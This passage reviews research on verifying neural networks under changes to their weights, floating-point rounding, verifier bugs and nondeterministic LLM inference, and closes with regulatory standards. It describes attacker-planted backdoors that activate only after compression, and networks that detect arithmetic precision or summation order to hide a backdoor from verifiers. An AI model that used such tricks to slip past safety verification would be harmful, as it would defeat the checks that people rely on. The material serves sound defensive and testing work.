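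The proof turns a standard ∃ℝ-complete problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether a system of equations, each of the form a + b = c or a × b = 1, has a solution. Each unknown becomes an uncertain weight, and the input is fixed at 1, so a single connection outputs the value of a weight and two connections in a row output the product of two weights. The condition on the network's output requires all the equations to hold, so the network can reach the forbidden output exactly when the system has a solution.

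The result holds even without ReLUs, in networks whose neurons only multiply and add, for which the usual questions about inputs are easy. The problem also stays just as hard when the allowed parameter ranges shrink as the network grows. For ReLU networks, deciding whether every allowed setting of the parameters is safe is complete for the complementary class ∀ℝ. The mixed-integer programs that some verifiers use therefore can't handle uncertain parameters without becoming impractically large, unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

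The result concerns only the worst case, and its construction uses some weights in two places. Convolutional layers in image networks also reuse weights, applying the same ones across the whole picture, but Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when every connection has its own weight. The case where only one parameter is uncertain is also open.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that adding a little random noise to a network's parameters does not make verification over inputs easy. Noise would make it easier if hard-to-verify networks depended on exact coincidences between their parameters, because noise would destroy those coincidences. A similar argument explains why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast in practice but slow on specially designed problems.

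The argument starts with a logic puzzle with m conditions. Either all of them can hold at once, or at most nine-tenths can. A ReLU network encodes the puzzle so that its highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. A threshold halfway between these values is m/60 from each. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every parameter shifts the output by less than m/60 with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8), which is more than 99.96% for 64 conditions.

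The noisy network therefore almost always still encodes the right answer. If a verifier were fast on every such network, on average over the noise, it could solve these puzzles quickly. Most computer scientists believe that is impossible, even for programs that use randomness. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are this hard to verify.

### How large a change is safe?

A guarantee is still possible if a verifier accepts a cautious bound instead of an exact answer. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derived bounds on how far the gap between two scores can shrink. If every weight in the last layer moves by at most ε, then

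new gap ≥ old gap − 2ε × (sum of the outputs of the neurons feeding that layer)

In the example with 100 neurons that each output 1 and a gap of 1, the label can't change for ε below 0.005. This limit is exact because the coordinated change described earlier closes the gap at 0.005. For changes in earlier layers, the bound is multiplied by the size of the weights in each later layer, so it can greatly overestimate the effect in a deep network.

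Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculated the smallest change that flips an output. For the last layer and a single input, its Euclidean size is

gap / (√2 × Euclidean size of the layer's input)

In the example this is 1 / (√2 × 10), or about 0.071, which is the Euclidean norm of 200 changes of 0.005 each. The exact formula also works for an earlier layer if the later layers can be run backwards near the input. For changes spread over several layers, the paper gives a lower limit, which replaces the layer's input with a Lipschitz constant that describes how fast the scores change with the parameters. The experiments used an estimate of this constant, and if the estimate is too low, the safe distance will be too large.

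If compression moves a model's parameters by less than such a limit, the label for the given input can't change. This matters for security because an attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision but contains a backdoor that becomes active only after compression. Evans and Tanner showed experimentally that approximating large tables of weights with simpler ones can activate such backdoors. Tests of the original model wouldn't reveal them, so anyone who compresses a model needs to test the compressed version.

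Worst-case limits are often too strict to be useful for quantisation. In the example, 4-bit rounding in steps of 0.1 moves a weight by up to 0.05, ten times the safe amount, so the guarantee no longer holds. But the label will probably stay the same, because rounding errors don't usually all push the gap in the same direction. If they are independent and spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the gap typically moves by about 0.41, and the bell-curve formula gives a chance of about 0.7% that a gap of 1 disappears.

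### Reusing a proof after a small change

An existing proof can sometimes cover an updated network. The two-ReLU network from the section on proofs computes

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Linear bounds proved that y is at least 0.35 when x₁ is between 0.7 and 1.3 and x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose fine-tuning moves each of the six weights by at most δ. The effect on y has two parts:

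- Each neuron's input moves by at most (1.3 + 0.8) × δ = 2.1δ. The last layer multiplies this by at most 1 + δ, and there are two neurons, so y moves by at most 4.2δ × (1 + δ).
- The neurons' original outputs are at most 2.1 and 1.1, so changing the last layer's two weights moves y by at most 3.2δ.

The total is 7.4δ + 4.2δ², which stays below 0.35 as long as δ is at most 0.046. An engineer who changes no weight by more than that can keep the old proof without rerunning the verifier. The property holds until δ reaches about 0.071, so the calculation is moderately conservative. Soltanalian uses the same kind of sum, in which each parameter's change counts in proportion to its greatest possible effect.

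If an update is too large for this, a verifier can still reuse some of its earlier work. In branch and bound, it takes time to find a good way to split the problem into cases. After a small update the same cases often work again, so the verifier can recompute their bounds and split further only those cases whose bounds no longer prove the specification. Shubham Ugare and colleagues built a verifier around this idea in 2023.

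Another approach is to check every faulty network that a single bit flip could produce, since their number is limited. Each collision-avoidance network in the ACAS Xu benchmark has about 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each, so there are about 416,000 possible single flips. A verifier can check each faulty network as it would any other, with the parameters fixed and only the inputs varying. At one second per network, this would take about five days. Checking every pair of flips at the same speed would take more than 2,700 years. A language model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has 128 billion possible single flips.

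### Making a network less sensitive to its parameters

Adversarial training can also target parameter changes, with the inner search looking for the most harmful small change to the parameters instead of the image. Tsai and colleagues observe that this is awkward because the search and the training step adjust the same numbers, one to raise the loss and the other to lower it. They replaced the search with their bound on the gap between scores, which a program can compute directly, and found that networks trained this way were more robust to weight changes. They also cite earlier work in which training against harmful weight changes made networks more robust to input changes.

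Liu and Chen protect an existing language model without retraining it. Since the worst flips affect weights that multiply unusually large values, their method mixes those values with others and adjusts the weights to compensate. For two channels with values 6 and 0, the mixed values are both 6/√2, or about 4.2. Spreading the 6 evenly over 768 channels would leave about 0.2 in each. With exact arithmetic, the network would still compute the same function, but an error in one weight would do much less damage. None of the tested models collapsed in 1,000 random trials. The protection made processing a prompt 5% to 14% slower, and it covers only the main weights, so a fault elsewhere could still cause a collapse.

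Hardware can also catch many faults before they affect an output. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair a single flipped bit, whatever the affected weight does in the network. Wurm notes that current protection relies on such codes and on redundancy, not on verification. These methods don't help with quantisation or fine-tuning, because the engineer changes the weights deliberately and the memory stores the new values correctly.

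## Does a proof still hold once the network is deployed?

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula with exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs it rounds after almost every operation. A property that is true of the formula can therefore be false of the running program. The verifier can also have bugs.

### The order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the numbers just above 1 are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart, and the computer rounds anything in between to the nearer one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show what this does to the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

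- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

A neuron in a large network may add thousands of products. A graphics processor splits this sum into parts, and how it splits the sum can depend on the chip, the software and the number of inputs it processes together. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input on two machines.

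A verifier can account for rounding in its own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Its bounds then hold for the network's exact formula, but the deployed network's output may still fall outside them.

### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that the formula and the running program can behave completely differently. They designed neurons that detect how a computer does its arithmetic. One computes

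2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

A neuron that computes (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ outputs 0 with 32-bit floating-point numbers, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. With 64-bit numbers it outputs 1. Another neuron adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it, which gives 512. If the computer instead adds the ones to the huge number one at a time and then subtracts the huge number, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

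The researchers connected these detectors to a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. With the precision detector, the network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. With one of the order detectors, it classified 0.11% correctly on a graphics processor when given one image at a time, and 98.11% when given ten at a time.

Eight verifiers, run in a total of ten configurations, all missed the precision backdoor and the one based on 512 ones. All ten configurations caught the easiest order backdoor, and four caught one of medium difficulty. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because the deployed network would still round.

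The experiment shows that these verifiers' guarantees don't extend to the deployed program. It doesn't measure how often a proof fails for an ordinary network, because these are deliberate attacks by someone who controls the weights, and the backdoor based on 512 ones did not activate in any of the eight environments tested.

If engineers know the exact precision and order of operations, interval bounds computed in the same way do contain the deployed output. An unknown order is harder to deal with. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, but a cruder limit is easy to calculate. For a sum of n numbers in any order, the rounding error is at most about

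(n − 1) × u × (sum of the numbers' absolute values)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For the neuron with 512 ones, this gives 513 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵, or about 1,026. A verifier that allowed for an error of that size would see that the result could be 0 instead of 512.

### Leaving room for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, applied this idea to Lipschitz certification, where the usual check is

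margin > L × ε

The Lipschitz constant L is usually an overestimate, so the resulting safety margin might absorb any rounding errors. Murray tested this on an existing, formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic.

Even with this caution, the certifier gave false guarantees. For each of three image classifiers, a search found 30 inputs whose label changed within the guaranteed distance. These distances were at most about two millionths. At the distances people normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search through ordinary 8-bit images found no failures in the same networks.

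Murray then altered the networks to make rounding worse, by adding a million or more to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a signal of 0.30 comes back as 0.3125. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier guaranteed 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search found failures for 24 of those. For a network that classifies small colour photographs, the search refuted 370 guarantees, or 7.9%. It may have missed others.

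Murray's solution is a stricter check, which in simplified form is

margin > L × ε + D

D is an allowance for how far rounding could move the scores, both at the certified input and anywhere within ε of it. The new check rejected every guarantee that the searches had refuted. It takes milliseconds per image and lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on the colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss.

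The method works for fully connected networks with ReLUs, on hardware that follows the usual rounding rules. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that confirms each step of a mathematical proof, but the certifier is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct in this way.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding can affect counterexamples too. The organisers of the 2025 verification competition found that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another, according to Kaulen and colleagues. They therefore scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting a counterexample that came within one millionth of a violation. The table shows how many verdicts were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample:

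| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

For every tool, the increase equals the number of proofs the organisers no longer accepted. NeuralSAT, for example, went from 1,382 accepted proofs to 1,370.

Those proofs may still have been correct. Suppose a property requires an output to stay above 0, and the output's lowest value in the region is 0.0000005. The property is true, but with a tolerance of one millionth, that lowest point counts as a counterexample.

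Ladner and colleagues explain that the 2026 competition changed the rule, so a counterexample now has to lie exactly within the allowed inputs, and the organisers run it in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample can overturn another tool's proof. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands. This makes the results reproducible, but the result for a borderline case may still change when the network is deployed with different software.

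### When the verifier has a bug

A false proof can go unnoticed for a long time if no other tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the tool Marabou reported proofs for every question about a set of vision transformers. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these proofs later turned out to be unreliable because of a problem with an external solver.

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on properties that its designers know to be false. They train small networks with two goals:

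- Get one chosen point near the edge of the allowed region slightly wrong.
- Resist PGD everywhere else in the region.

The designers keep a planted counterexample only if AutoAttack and a much longer PGD search both fail to find it. In two networks they examined, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from an input with the right label, which helps explain why the searches missed them.

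The original benchmark has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Any tool that reports a proof of a property with one of these counterexamples has a bug. The designers also included properties without planted counterexamples, so a developer can't pass by answering "false" every time.

The test exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two shared a bug in a software library they use to compute bounds. Some image networks contain a layer that averages the values in a small window as it slides across the image. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and silently computed wrong bounds when it didn't. Because both tools had this bug, their agreement was no evidence that a property held. The library's developers have fixed it.

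The 2026 competition used a new version with 60 properties. The organisers accepted proofs for 14 of them, so not every property is false. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong or unsupported verdicts and α,β-CROWN gave one. A verifier that makes no errors on such a benchmark may still be unsound, because it may have a bug that affects only layer types the benchmark doesn't contain.

### Proofs that another program can check

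A verifier could instead output its proof as a certificate that a simpler program can check. For the two-ReLU network from the section on proofs, with ε = 0.3, the certificate could list the proof's two cases, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂, with the formula for y and its lower bound in each (0.4 and 1.4).

A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that the arithmetic is right. It can use exact fractions, and its result doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases. A bug in the search might then prevent the verifier from finding a proof, but a correct checker would still reject a false one.

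Certificates for real networks can be very long, because a branch-and-bound proof may contain a huge number of cases. Zhou and colleagues add that existing methods are tied to particular verifiers. The competition's organisers describe mandatory certificates as a long-term goal. Aviation rules already require developers to show that a tool is reliable if its output replaces a check they would otherwise have to make. Reliability should be easier to show for a small checker than for a whole verifier.

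A certificate covers the version of the network that the checker examines. If the checker models the network in exact arithmetic, the certificate does not account for rounding in the deployed version.

### Why a chatbot can answer the same question differently

A language model that always picks the most probable token can still give different answers to the same prompt, because rounding during the computation can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens ranks first. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once two runs pick different tokens, the rest of their answers can differ completely.

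The researchers tested four models with random sampling off, in 12 set-ups that combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. Batch size is the number of requests the computer processes together. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. FP32 is a 32-bit number format.

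| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, which gives rounding more chances to change a token. The competition has only 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the largest BF16 figure for any of the four models was 1.6 points.

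Users of online services see the same effect because other people's requests change the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies this as the main reason that such services give varying answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to a summary of the post, the company sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with random sampling off and got 80 different answers. When it used software that adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

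Only some variations change the final answer. When Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server in *Detent*, a model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. This rate is still enough to confuse a comparison between two versions of a model. If an update changes 3% of answers, a tester needs to know how many would have changed anyway, and can find out by running the old version twice under different loads.

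Several remedies exist, and most of them slow the model down:

- **More precise arithmetic.** Yuan and colleagues store the parameters in 16 bits to save memory but calculate in 32 bits. This removes most of the variation, though not all of it on every test.
- **A fixed order of addition.** SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, both offer this. Xin and colleagues found that it made each token take 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed a repeatable answer cut the output of the whole batch by 56%.
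- **Fixing only the choice of routine.** Many fast routines already add each request's numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. The variation comes from software that switches between routines as the batch changes. *Detent* fixes that choice in advance, and each token takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as usual.
- **Padding.** *CoRun* (2026) fills up each batch so that the model always processes a repeatable size.

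A fixed order for every batch size may still not be enough if the operator changes the number of processors that share a model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains that changing this number can change how the computer splits the sums.

A fixed order of operations would make a test result reproducible, and a verifier also needs one to bound the output of a deployed network tightly. But a reproducible answer could still be wrong, or change with a small change in the wording.

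### What regulators and standards ask for

A single robustness score or proof isn't sufficient evidence that a network is safe under any major standard. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, but it doesn't prescribe a test or a value of ε. These requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

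ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, deals most directly with proof. It describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness, for example by showing that its output stays stable throughout a region of inputs. Whoever applies the standard decides how much robustness to require.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about the training data, the design, the tests and the system's behaviour on the road. A proof can be part of that evidence, alongside statistical tests and monitoring.

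In aviation, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, for developing machine-learning systems. It was still a draft in 2025. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published guidance in 2024 that discusses formal methods as one way to show that a network is stable and robust. The guidance also distinguishes the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft. Developers have to assess how converting one to the other affects the network's behaviour, and then verify the converted version as well. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed rules.
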